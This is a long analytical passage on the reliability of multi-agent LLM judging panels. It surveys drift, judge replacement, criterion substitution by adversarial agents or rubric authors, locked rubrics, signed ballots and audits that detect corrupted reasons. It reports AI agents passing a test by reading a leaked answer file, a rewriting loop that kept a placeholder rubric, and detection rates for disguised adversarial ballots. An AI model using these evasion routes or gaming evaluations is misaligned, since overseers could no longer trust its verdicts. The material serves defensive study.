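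A changed verdict can also be a better one. In one example from the paper, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but under the original policy a judge called the refusal unsafe every time. With the policy's exceptions moved to the front, the judge called it safe, which looks right.

Panels have some protection against this kind of drift if their members run on different models. For any two judges in the study, both changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the items where at least one did. If seven agents agree on a verdict and each has an independent 9% chance of changing its vote because of the layout, at least four will change about once in 540 cases. A 4–3 majority is much less safe. A majority vote doesn't cancel out the shift from strict to lenient, because that shift pushes every judge in the same direction.

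### Replacing the judge

An operator may replace a judge to save money or to use a better model, and a provider can update a model without changing its name. In either case, a different model then interprets the same criterion. In the study by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with Claude Haiku on 88% of verdicts but with Gemini on only 63%, on identical items under the same policy. Replacing GPT-5.4 mini with Gemini would have changed 37% of its verdicts, far more than any harmless edit to the policy did.

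A change like that could mean that the new judge is more capable, has different biases or does badly on different kinds of item, or that the software parses its answers differently. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, a problem Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

Two judges can be equally accurate but apply different standards. Given 50 good reports and 50 bad ones, one judge might pass 45 of the good and 15 of the bad, making 80 correct decisions. Another might pass 35 of the good and 5 of the bad, also making 80 correct decisions. Replacing the first judge with the second lowers the pass rate from 60% to 40%, but a test that measures only accuracy shows no change.

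Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of one open model, Qwen3, and four successive releases of another, MiniMax M2, on four datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both gains came from moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, which raised accuracy on one adversarial set of paired answers from 46.3% to 61.7% (guessing gives 50%). None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference. The largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest on two of the datasets, though their margins of error overlap.

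The judges' biases did change. When the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, Qwen3 1.7B changed its choice 32% of the time, compared with 12–15% for the MiniMax models. Harmless padding affected 54.7% of its choices, compared with about 13% of theirs. The small judge was partly rewarding position and length regardless of its instructions, and replacing it with a MiniMax model would remove most of that bias. This drift would be an improvement, but it would still make old and new scores hard to compare.

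Some apparent changes come from the software that processes the judges' answers. In the team's debate experiment, the program counted an unreadable answer in the first round as a vote for option A, and it didn't record how often this happened. Some pairs of judges finished as much as 31.7 points more accurate than they were in the first round, but Yang and colleagues don't attribute the gain to the discussion because the default votes may explain part of it. Gemini had a similar problem in the policy tests. Counting its unreadable answers as changed verdicts would raise the rate at which harmless edits changed its verdicts from 7.6% to 26.6%.

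Replacing a model affects a panel more when more of its agents run on that model. In a panel of seven, replacing one agent's model leaves the other six applying the old standard, but if all seven share a model, one update changes the standard behind every vote at once.

### Discussions that slide to another question

A group can also lose track of its question while talking. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this "problem drift". They ran debates among three agents for seven rounds on ten tasks and scored the group's answer after each round. If M is the score of an answer between 0 and 1, the change in round r is

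M(answer in round r) − M(answer in round r − 1)

and a debate has drifted if these changes add up to a negative number over several rounds. All the scores in between cancel out, so the sum is simply the last score minus the first.

Over seven rounds, more debates got worse than improved on all ten tasks. On questions of knowledge, reasoning and ethics, 4.7–8.7% got worse and 3.7–8.1% improved. On summarising, paraphrasing and translating, 54–70% got worse. Most debates that drifted never returned to their earlier score; only 9% did for translation and 45% for questions of ethics.

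A falling score is only indirect evidence that the question has changed. The researchers scored the summaries, paraphrases and translations by their similarity to a reference text, and agents often made small changes to the phrasing. Such changes can lower a group's score even when it is still answering the right question. Eight human experts examined 170 of the debates that had drifted and most often blamed a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%), none of which is the same as adopting a new criterion.

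On the task closest to criterion drift, which tests whether an answer follows instructions, 20.8% of debates drifted at some point, more than on any of the knowledge or reasoning tasks. The agents often raised points unrelated to the instructions and had trouble deciding how to follow them. A panel that has to apply a written criterion faces much the same difficulty.

One member can mislead the rest. In one debate, an agent playing an English instructor introduced a logical error, and the others accepted it without question. That agent was trying to help, so the case shows how easily a group can follow a member's mistake but is not evidence of how often a saboteur would succeed.

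Becker and colleagues also tried a repair. The same model compared successive answers, and if it rated the latest one worse, a fourth agent gave the group advice. This reduced the number of drifting debates by 31%. A judging panel needs a slightly different check, one that detects changes in its standard, because a panel that has adopted a looser standard may still apply it very well.

### Verdicts that nobody uses

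Suppose the rules tell the seven agents to answer "disputed" when one cited source supports an important claim and another contradicts it. If the agents always choose "pass" or "fail" anyway, they are applying a different rule from the one they received.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested how judges use such an option. The judges read a claim with its evidence and could answer that the evidence supported it, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", forbade the judges to pick a side in those cases and gave three examples of the label.

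A panel of three judges picked a side on 18.7% of 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, even though a three-way tie counted as "conflicting". Four other judges, working alone, picked a side on 21.3–48.0% of the same claims. The panel was a separate experiment, so its lower rate doesn't show that voting helps. On a second dataset, which artificially mixes supporting and refuting evidence, the four judges picked a side 24.0–38.0% of the time, and their ranking reversed.

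The judges did about as badly when the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. This suggests that they generally tend to give a verdict even when they should withhold one. Xu says training may cause this by rewarding a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, but the experiments don't test that. More searching may help when evidence is missing, but it won't help when a judge already has both sides and ignores one.

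Picking a side could be an ordinary error if the judge overlooked the conflict. To test this, Xu asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence had two sides. The check was valid for two of the four judges. Where the evidence did conflict and they had earlier picked a side, those two recognised the conflict in about two thirds of claims. They reported a conflict in less than 12% of claims where picking a side had been right. These judges could often recognise the conflict when asked directly, but they hadn't used the verdict meant for it.

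It is less certain that the labels are right. Nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" label in the fact-checking dataset. Xu began a check but didn't finish it. One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%. Many careful readers would probably give the same answer, because they would take the qualification to be about a narrower claim. Some of the measured failures may therefore be reasonable disagreements about how much conflict the label requires.

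### Changing the criterion on purpose

Criterion substitution is drift that someone causes on purpose. Whoever writes the rubric, the written instructions that set out the criterion, is in the best position to do this and doesn't need a vote, because every agent reads the rubric. In the policy tests, a more lenient version almost always moved verdicts in the intended direction.

Softening a single word may have little effect. Changing "must not" to "should avoid" moved at most 6.1% of verdicts beyond the effect of repetition, so an author who wants a large shift may have to make a more visible edit. Changes to presentation are subtler. Describing safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour tilted three of the four small judges towards "safe", though for two of them the result was only just statistically significant. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes mostly moved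 verdicts towards "unsafe". Edits to a rubric can also pass validation and still shift a judge's preferences on other items.

The operator can get a similar result without changing the rubric by choosing which judge to use. In the example of the two judges that were each right on 80 of 100 reports, an operator who wanted more passes would keep the one that passes 60, and could truthfully say that the other was no more accurate.

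An adversarial voter has to shift the criterion through the discussion, for example by remarking that "supported" surely means "consistent with the cited sources". This is safer than lying about the heat pump, because any agent can check the article for the 30% figure, but no text settles what "supported" means. The adversary can add the usual pressure of numbers, expertise and repetition. If the agents keep notes from one report to the next, a reading they accept once may affect every later verdict.

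An adversary can also argue for a stricter reading. A competitor that wants the report to fail can insist on the literal wording, under which one unsupported date is enough to fail it, whether or not the operator wanted that. When a criterion leaves room for interpretation, some agent has to propose a reading, and an honest agent may propose the same one as an adversary. Their motives differ, but the other agents can't observe them. They could ask whether the agent would accept the same reading for a rival's report, but an adversary can say yes.

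The company that wrote the report can put its preferred standard into the report. For example, it might include a short note on method that defines a claim as "supported" if a cited source covers the same topic. Unlike a hidden instruction to answer "pass", the note is visible and looks like something a careful author would include. Agents that accept this definition still apply the criterion, but they interpret "supported" in a way that suits the company.

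The same move is possible in mathematics. An agent that can't prove a statement may redefine one of its terms until the statement becomes easy, and then prove that version correctly. A panel that checks only whether each step follows from the last will accept the proof. To catch the change, the panel also has to check that the definitions are still the ones in the original problem.

These routes follow from how panels work, but the experiments only partly support them. Weng and colleagues changed the policy themselves and tested single judges, and Becker and colleagues didn't instruct any agent to change the question. It is therefore unknown how often an adversarial voter could persuade a panel to adopt a new reading of the criterion.

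### Why the number of adversaries doesn't measure the danger

A bad vote changes the count by one, but a new reading of the criterion can change the vote of every honest agent that accepts it. The table shows the percentage chance that a panel of seven wrongly passes a report like the one about the heat pump, which fails under the stated criterion and passes under the looser one. Each honest agent applies its own reading correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the adversary always votes "pass".

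| Honest agents using the looser reading | No adversary on the panel | One adversary on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 37.4 | 70.9 |
| 4 | 62.6 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 95.2 |
| 6 | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| 7 | 96.7 | – |

Three adversaries that only vote would get this report through 59.0% of the time. One adversary that persuades three honest agents succeeds 70.9% of the time, and one that persuades all six succeeds 98.3% of the time. A rubric author who changes how the whole panel reads the criterion succeeds 96.7% of the time with no adversary on the panel. The usual breaking point of four votes out of seven still holds for false ballots, but it gives no protection here, because the votes that decide the verdict come from honest agents.

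Adding honest agents doesn't help either if they all receive the new reading. By the jury theorem, a larger panel is then more likely to answer the wrong question correctly, so a panel of 21 is even more likely to pass the report than a panel of seven.

The drift could also be hard to detect from the panel's record. The agents remain as accurate as before on every report where the two readings lead to the same verdict. If the readings lead to different verdicts on one report in twenty, adopting the looser one lowers the panel's overall accuracy from 96.7% to 92.0%, which an operator might attribute to a difficult batch. But the company writes its own report, so it can make sure that the two readings lead to different verdicts on it.

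The votes on that report don't look unusual either. Seven agents that have all adopted the looser reading split on it in the same proportions as seven agents judging a good report under the stated criterion, and their past accuracy is the same. Their written reasons may differ, however. If an agent votes "pass" because the article "covers similar pumps", anyone who compares that reason with the criterion can see that the agent applied a looser standard.

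## Fixing the criterion before the vote

If one new reading of the criterion can change every honest vote, the obvious defence is for the operator to fix the criterion before anyone sees the report and keep it unchanged until the verdict. The operator can fix the wording and how agents interpret it, and can tie each ballot to the version of the criterion used.

For the seven agents, the wording could become "every factual claim, unless it is common knowledge, needs a cited source that states it or gives the figures to calculate it". That is harder to reinterpret than "supported by a cited source", but agents can still disagree about what counts as common knowledge. To help them read the criterion the same way, the operator can add worked examples, such as the boiling point of water, which needs no source, and the heat pump's 30% saving, which fails the criterion. The operator can also describe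 when to use each verdict and require every agent to quote the sentence it relies on. Each ballot can carry an identifier for the version of the criterion the agent applied, so nobody can count it under another version.

### One rubric for every comparison

A judge's standard can shift from one comparison to the next even when nobody tries to change it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this "situational preference". They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 models compare every pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time. When all six answers came from one model, and so were similar in quality, even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different preferences in the two orders on 25% of pairs.

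They also checked whether each judge's preferences were consistent. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences can't be put in a ranking. For each question, they counted the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments needed about four changes on the similar answers.

To fix this, the judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair. Contradictions within pairs fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that contradicted itself on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%. By comparison, replacing the best single judge with a panel of three models cut contradictions within pairs by 2–13%.

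Part of the gain may come from having a written rubric at all, since the alternative was judging without one. A judge can also be consistent and wrong, for example if its rubric always rewards the longer answer. A panel also needs a single shared rubric, because if each of the seven agents wrote its own, the panel would have seven stable criteria instead of one.

### Locking the reading

Agents can interpret even a shared rubric differently, especially when they give scores. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which concerns programming lessons, addresses this by giving each judge a concrete description of what earns a 5, a 3 or a 1. Scores of 2 and 4 have no description, so the judge still has to decide what earns them.

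Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, go further with a system called RULERS. A language model first turns a human rubric into a list of qualities, a checklist, descriptions of the score levels and rules for what evidence each check requires. Software saves this bundle and reuses it unchanged for every text. The judge then marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. Software checks whether the citations meet the rules. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

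The table shows agreement with human scores when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The measure is a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. "Calibrated" means the plain scores went through the same last step.

| Task | Plain rubric | Plain rubric, calibrated | RULERS | RULERS without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
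| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The full system does clearly better than a plain rubric, but calibration alone closes between a third and just over half of the gap. Removing the lock, so that the judge reads the raw rubric afresh each time, lowers the scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The standard errors of the unlocked scores are 0.02 to 0.05, so no single drop is convincing alone, but all four scores fall, which suggests that locking helps a little.

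Locking also makes the drafting step more important. Hong and colleagues don't assume that the model would draft the same bundle twice from the same rubric. Whoever runs that step could repeat it until it produced a convenient checklist, then lock that one. The lock would keep the reading from changing, even if it was unfair from the start. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that a vague rubric may produce a vague bundle.

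The evidence rules are probably the most useful part for the seven agents. An agent that has to quote from the report can pass the check by quoting the sentence about the 30% saving. But the cited article doesn't contain that figure, so if agents have to quote the figure from the article, any that have adopted the looser reading must say so or leave the field empty.

### Grading the criteria one by one

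An operator can also split a broad criterion into narrow ones and put each to a separate vote. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an evaluation contract. An expert writes the criteria, gives each a weight and sets the score needed to pass. Software checks any criterion that has one exact answer. For the rest, five judges each vote yes or no, and a criterion counts as met only if more than half vote yes. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that are met.

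Looram and colleagues had two juries grade the same work, one made up of five large open models and the other of five small ones, to see how much the judges still matter under a fixed contract. The juries agreed on 75.9–89.6% of the criteria, depending on which model had done the work. Replacing the jury could therefore change up to a quarter of the individual decisions, even though the wording stayed the same. The results for whole tasks were often more stable because some of the differences cancelled out. The comparison measures only agreement, so it can't show which jury was right.

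The small models also split 3–2 on about 30% of criteria, compared with 6–12% for the large ones, so a single adversary would have far more chances to change a result on a panel of small models.

When a report has to meet every criterion, separate votes can reject many good reports, and allowing even one failed vote can loosen the standard a great deal. Suppose the seven agents vote on each claim separately, are right 80% of the time and err independently. The panel judges each claim correctly 96.7% of the time, but a report with 20 well-supported claims passes all 20 votes only 51% of the time. If the operator allows one failed vote, that rises to 86%, but a report with one unsupported claim among its 20 then passes 54% of the time, up from 2%.

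### Tying each ballot to what it judged

The hashes that keep sealed ballots secret can also identify a text. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even a comma changes it. With a good function, nobody can find a second text that gives the same string. If a ballot includes the hash of its criterion, anyone who has the criterion can recompute the hash and check that the two match. If the agent also signs the ballot with a private key, nobody without the key can alter the vote or attach it to another criterion unnoticed.

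He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, use such ballots in a system where AI agents propose changes to cloud infrastructure, such as opening a firewall, and other agents vote on whether the change is safe. Each signed ballot contains:

- the vote, a confidence score and the reasons;
- a hash of the proposed change together with the conditions that must still hold afterwards;
- a hash of the evidence;
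- a number that identifies the current state of the system;
- the agent's identity and role.

Before the change goes ahead, software recomputes the hashes and rejects any ballots that don't match. An attacker therefore can't reuse an approval for a different change, with different evidence, or after the system's state has changed.

The ballot names each agent's role, such as security auditor, but contains no hash of that role's guidelines for judging. Someone could therefore rewrite the guidelines without invalidating any hash or signature. For the seven agents, the hash should cover everything that determines the standard, including the worked examples, the permitted verdicts and each agent's instructions.

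A matching hash proves which text the ballot refers to, but not that the agent read or understood it, since an agent can copy a hash without opening the document. He and Yu similarly note that the software can guarantee that no change goes ahead without valid ballots, but whether the change is safe still depends on the judges. In their tests, the share of unsafe changes that got through fell from 18.5% with a single judge to 0.3%. That comparison also includes diverse models, weighted votes and vetoes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the hashes.

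A hash of the criterion also doesn't reveal a change in the model that applies it. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to look for failures such as false claims. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day when a vendor upgraded one judge's model. They traced the drop to the measurement. An operator could notice such a change sooner by regularly testing the judges on old cases with known verdicts.

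### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

When a system rewrites its own instructions, the criterion needs protection from that system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one model repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions for rating code, and software kept whichever version came closest to the reference scores. In one round the model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software kept the placeholder.

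Wahi uses ordinary software to reject any change that adds too many examples, makes too many edits, tells the model to use forbidden tools or alters the output format. No model can overrule a rejection. Another model reviews each change the software accepts, and a new test decides whether the change stays. Wahi counts 13 changes or results that these checks stopped over about 50 rounds. The count includes the empty rubric, although elsewhere the paper says that only a human reviewer caught it.

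Another safeguard is to include a test case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi discovered the value of such a case by accident, when one case wrongly required agents to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed all 47 cases, including this one, because they had found a file containing the answers. Without access to the file, the score was 68.1%.

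These checks examine the form of a change, so they can miss one that is well formed but wrong. A software fault once reversed some human labels, so that contracts without required tax clauses counted as compliant. The loop then deleted the correct tax rules from an agent's instructions because removing them made the agent agree more closely with the labels. An adversary who could supply false labels might get the same result on purpose.

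Wahi also argues that limiting what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value. Four rounds of rewriting the code judge's rubric produced no improvement. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43% to 52% of 54 codebases. That is a gain of only five codebases over the previous round and three over the original rubric. The figures come from single runs, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Still, specifying the order of the output takes little effort, so a fixed criterion should include it.

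### When the first criterion is wrong

The strongest argument against fixing a criterion in advance is that its author may not yet know what it should be. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, people who graded outputs worked out their criteria partly by grading. If a criterion is written before the first report arrives, agents that follow it strictly may therefore give verdicts its author doesn't want.

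MagicSchool had this problem on a large scale. Over six months its judges reported 140,000 failures, and a second model that re-examined them did not confirm 94%. Rohlfs and colleagues revised 21 judges. They softened most of the rubrics, chose a model for each judge, and ran most of the judges several times, reporting a failure only if every run found one. One old rubric counted a reply as sycophantic if it contained three phrases of praise. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

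On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of reported failures fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so false alarms fell by 99%. The team made all its changes at once, so this result alone doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed. On three of the judges, running the same model three times instead of once cut reports by about 40%, and the team's records suggest that the rubrics caused most of the remaining drop. This is evidence that Wahi's conclusion, that rewriting a rubric achieves little, doesn't hold in general.

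The 99% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Rohlfs and colleagues tuned the judges on the same cases they used to measure the improvement and checked the earlier reports less thoroughly than the later ones. But even a much smaller reduction would be a strong argument against locking the original rubrics.

Returning "fail" only when every run finds a failure suits repeated runs of an honest model. It would be a poor rule for the seven agents, because the company could block every "fail" with just one of them.

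A related objection is that a fixed judge will agree less with its users as the cases change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this with customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. Each judge received a stream of 500 conversation turns, and the mix of scores changed abruptly after turn 214. Some judges kept their original prompt. For others, software revised the prompt up to six times, using the human ratings of earlier turns.

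When GPT-5.4 nano judged streams that began with low scores, one method that rewrote only the rubric gave these median results. The error is the average distance from the human rating.

| Part of the stream | Error with revisions | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.38 | 54% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.67 | 8% higher |
| After the next revision | 0.72 | 4% higher |
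| End of the stream | 0.48 | 32% lower |

These figures support revision, since the revised judge did better before the change and again at the end. They don't show that the fixed judge got worse. The percentages imply that the original prompt's error fell from about 0.8 before the change to 0.6 just after it, and stayed near 0.9 with the other judge, Gemma 4. The revised prompt did get worse, apparently because the software had fitted it closely to the earlier cases. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but don't claim to have proved it.

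Revising sooner helped. When software started a revision as soon as the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4, a similar method had an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 under the fixed schedule. But the software received an accurate human rating after every turn, which few operators could afford. The experiment also changed the mix of cases, not what people wanted from the judge, so it can't show how well revisions would follow users who change their minds.

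### Revising between cases

The criterion has to stay the same from before the panel sees a report until the verdict, but the operator can revise it before the next report. If the operator announces and numbers each revision, everyone knows which standard applied to which report. *Autorubric* (2026) gives a small example of such a record. It documents release 1.5.3 of a grading framework, but states that its main results came from version 0.3.2 and doesn't present them as reflecting later changes to the prompts.

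Such a rule answers much of the objection. MagicSchool could have made all its changes under it. The people in Shankar's study could also have kept refining their criteria, as long as they regraded earlier outputs on which the old and new criteria differed.

The timing matters because once the agents know that the heat pump figure isn't in the cited article, anyone who argues over the meaning of "supported" knows which reading would pass the report, and so whom each reading favours. Most of the agents don't know this before the report arrives, but the company does, and it could press for a looser wording first and submit the report afterwards. If revision is moved out of the discussion, an adversary would therefore target the revision process instead.

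The operator therefore needs to test each revision before using it. Rohlfs and colleagues kept 570 examples of unmistakable failures, and every judge they put into use caught all the examples assigned to it. They rejected one revised rubric because it passed a reply that ignored a student's distress and answered only the schoolwork question. Such a test limits how far a criterion can be loosened, but it contains no borderline cases, so the operator can't use it to estimate how many moderate failures the softer rubrics now miss. The operator could add reports on which the old and new wording lead to different verdicts, and have someone outside the panel decide which verdict is right. The test should also include old cases, since Kleinkop and colleagues' revised prompts did badly when the mix of cases changed.

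The rule causes the most trouble for a report that exposes a gap in the criterion. Suppose that, under the original criterion, a report states without a source that water boils at 100°C. The report fails under the literal wording, though everyone may agree that the wording is wrong. Making an exception would let an adversary ask for exceptions too, but without one the panel returns a verdict that nobody wants. A reasonable compromise is for the panel to apply the wording as written and flag the problem, so that the operator can openly overrule the verdict and revise the criterion for later reports. This takes up the operator's time, and an adversary could exploit that by constantly flagging problems.

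A stable, published criterion also lets a company tailor its writing to that criterion. Hong and colleagues warn that people may learn the scoring patterns of a standardised judge and write to suit them. For example, the company could add a citation after every sentence, each to a source that contains the right words but means something else. Keeping the test cases secret helps, but keeping the criterion secret would prevent honest authors from following it.

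### What a fixed criterion leaves open

Locking a bad criterion before the vote makes its mistakes consistent. If MagicSchool had locked its rule about three phrases of praise, judges that followed it faithfully would have flagged warm but useful feedback every time. Better agents, a larger panel and valid hashes would not have helped. Someone outside the panel has to compare the verdicts with the criterion's purpose.

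An adversary can also leave the criterion unchanged and ignore it when voting. Even if a fixed criterion keeps every honest agent from accepting the looser reading, three adversaries that vote "pass" still get the heat pump report through more than half the time, and four always do. Their ballots can cite the right version of the criterion and carry a valid signature.

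## Auditing which votes and reasons may count

A signature shows who cast a ballot and which criterion it refers to, but not whether its reasons hold up. To check the reasons, the operator can run an admissibility audit before counting the votes, which tests each ballot against stated conditions and excludes those that fail. Unlike weighting agents by their record, the audit excludes a ballot that fails even if the agent that cast it has a good record. The audit's detection rate is the share of adversarial ballots it excludes, and its false exclusion rate is the share of honest ballots it excludes.

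### Admissible ballots can be wrong

A ballot that meets the audit's conditions is admissible, but its vote can still be wrong. Suppose one of the seven agents checks 199 of a report's claims, quotes a source for each and votes "pass", but overlooks the 200th claim, a date that no source supports. Every reason it gives is sound, so the ballot is admissible, but the report should have failed. Another agent votes "fail" on the heat pump report because it distrusts the company. That vote is right, but an audit of reasons would exclude it because the reason has nothing to do with the criterion. The operator loses a correct vote, but may accept the loss because the same distrust would also make the agent fail a good report.

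An operator can set four conditions, each harder to check than the one before:

1. The ballot has a valid form, with a permitted verdict and every field filled in.
2. The evidence it cites exists.
3. That evidence supports the reasons.
4. The reasons address the criterion.

Suppose one agent passes the heat pump report because "the article gives the 30% figure". The article exists but doesn't contain the figure, so the ballot fails the third condition. A second agent passes the report because "the article covers similar pumps". This is true, so the ballot meets the third condition. It fails only the fourth, because the criterion requires support for the figure itself. An audit without the fourth condition would catch false statements about the evidence but miss a vote based on a different criterion.

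Ordinary software can check the first two conditions. The other two require someone or something that can interpret text, and a structured record can make that easier. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format that lists the claim, the evidence, the tests applied, what is missing, the verdict and the warrant, which is the often unstated assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. For the second agent, the warrant would be that covering similar pumps is enough, and an auditor who sees that in writing can reject it. Chang and Chang stress that scores based on these records measure compliance with a stated policy, not the quality of the reasoning.

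### Five ways to look for corrupted reasons

Xu and Ounis compared five instruments for detecting bad reasons. Panels of ten agents, two of them adversarial, judged claims about the climate. Each agent submitted a verdict, a list of evidence identifiers and a written explanation. In this test, the adversaries voted for the most common honest verdict and cited only real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning in one of two ways:

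- In a scope shift, the adversary makes the conclusion broader or narrower than the evidence allows, for example by turning "some regions" into "all regions".
- In a reasoning substitution, it replaces the argument with one that the evidence doesn't support.

Each attack had a plain version and a disguised one, in which the adversary also imitated the honest agents' vocabulary, sentence structure, length and confidence.

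The five instruments each gave every ballot a suspicion score:

- Word overlap compares a ballot's words with the words that appear in more than half of the other ballots. The score is one minus the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set.
- Embedding distance uses a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. The score is the ballot's distance from the centre of the honest ballots.
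- Evidence overlap compares the evidence that a ballot cites with the evidence that most of the others cite.
- An entailment model estimates whether the cited evidence contradicts any sentence of the explanation.
- A model auditor, GPT-4o, rates from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supports the explanation, without knowing which agents are adversarial.

Xu and Ounis set each instrument's cut-off to exclude 5% of honest ballots. The table shows the resulting detection rates as percentages. The entailment test combined the plain and disguised versions, so its figures appear twice.

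| Instrument | Scope shift, plain | Scope shift, disguised | Substitution, plain | Substitution, disguised | Attacks per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 38 | 40 | 80 | 68 | 50 |
| Embedding distance | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| Evidence overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Entailment model | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Model auditor | 30 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Word overlap did best, although it measures only how closely a ballot resembles the others and checks none of the four conditions. Its audit can also be repeated exactly on any computer, whereas recomputed embeddings can differ very slightly. Evidence overlap caught nothing because the adversaries cited the same kind of real evidence as everyone else. The entailment model caught only 5% of substituted arguments, possibly because it tested for contradictions, and an argument can lack support without contradicting anything. None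 of the instruments checked whether the reasons addressed the criterion, so the comparison provides no evidence about catching a substituted criterion.

The model auditor's catch rates of 10% to 50% are each based on only ten attacks. One catch in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and five in ten with a rate from 19% to 81%. Over all four kinds of attack, the auditor caught 13 of 40. It also trails word overlap by less than the table suggests, since word overlap caught 30–60% in the pilot study on the same ten claims.

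### Honest reasons vary more than attacks move them

Xu and Ounis attribute the poor results to the variety among honest agents. They measure the difference between two texts as the angle between their embeddings. In the pilot, half of the honest ballots were more than 30° from the centre of the honest group, and a tenth were more than 57° away. The median attack was 33° to 49° away, depending on its type. A cut-off that keeps nine in ten honest ballots therefore also admits the typical attack.

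GPT-4o's ratings of attacks and honest ballots overlapped similarly, partly because some honest explanations were poor. One was an assertion with no evidence. GPT-4o rated 32% of the attacks and 2% of the honest ballots 4 out of 10 or lower. A low rating is therefore a useful warning, but most attacks don't receive one. Nobody compared these ratings with human judgments.

Word overlap caught between 38% and 80% of the attacks on explanations of this kind, so Xu and Ounis go too far when they conclude that no filter can work when honest agents vary this much. The variation makes embedding distance ineffective and probably limits a model auditor, but a filter based on a different feature of the text may work.

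One possible remedy is to give agents less freedom in how they write. In a separate test on eight claims, Xu and Ounis replaced free explanations with answers of at most six words. The median distance for honest answers fell from about 25° to 1°, while attacks stayed at about 39°. Detection by embedding distance rose from 38% to 50%, but detection by word overlap fell from 81% to 50%, so the best method for short answers did worse than the best one for free text. These differences are uncertain because each format had only 16 attacks. Very short answers also leave little reasoning to audit. Requiring the seven agents to quote the source would be a more useful restriction.

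These results are hard to apply to an adversary that wants a wrong verdict, because it has to defend a false conclusion, which may give an auditor more to find. In another test, the same embedding model separated attacks from honest texts almost perfectly when the attacks argued for a different verdict. But the model may only have been detecting disagreement, which would also appear in texts by honest dissenters.

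A more careful adversary could also defeat word overlap. "The saving depends on the climate and not the pump" has the same words as "The saving depends on the pump and not the climate". Xu and Ounis identify this kind of attack as the next one to test. So far, the detection rates come from one small model, GPT-4o mini, attacking panels of agents that run on the same model.

### Requiring evidence before a judge can overrule the panel

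An audit can also limit what a deciding judge may do. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, let a judge overrule a majority only if it has evidence. For questions about a set of documents, the rule has four steps:

1. If the majority's answer appears word for word in the documents, it stands.
2. If it doesn't, but the judge's preferred answer does, the judge's answer wins.
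3. If neither appears, but a separately derived answer does, that answer wins.
4. Otherwise the majority's answer stands.

The judge's confidence has no effect. Of 300 HotpotQA questions, the majority answered 46 correctly, the judge with full authority 47, and the rule 52. According to the reported significance test, the rule got six questions right that the majority got wrong, and none the other way around. Zhang and colleagues also report a gain on arithmetic, from 55.8% to 58.2%. That result doesn't test the evidence requirement, because the system used a separately derived answer whenever the software could read it.

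Zhang and colleagues then tested the rule, without further changes, on 30 new questions. The majority was right on six, the judge on three and the rule on eight. The rule overturned the majority eight times, correcting two answers and replacing six wrong answers with other wrong ones. It never overturned a correct majority, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize correct answers, because there were only six and a rule that overturned eight answers at random would have had a 13% chance of leaving them all unchanged. The candidate answers came from versions of one small model, and none of them was adversarial.

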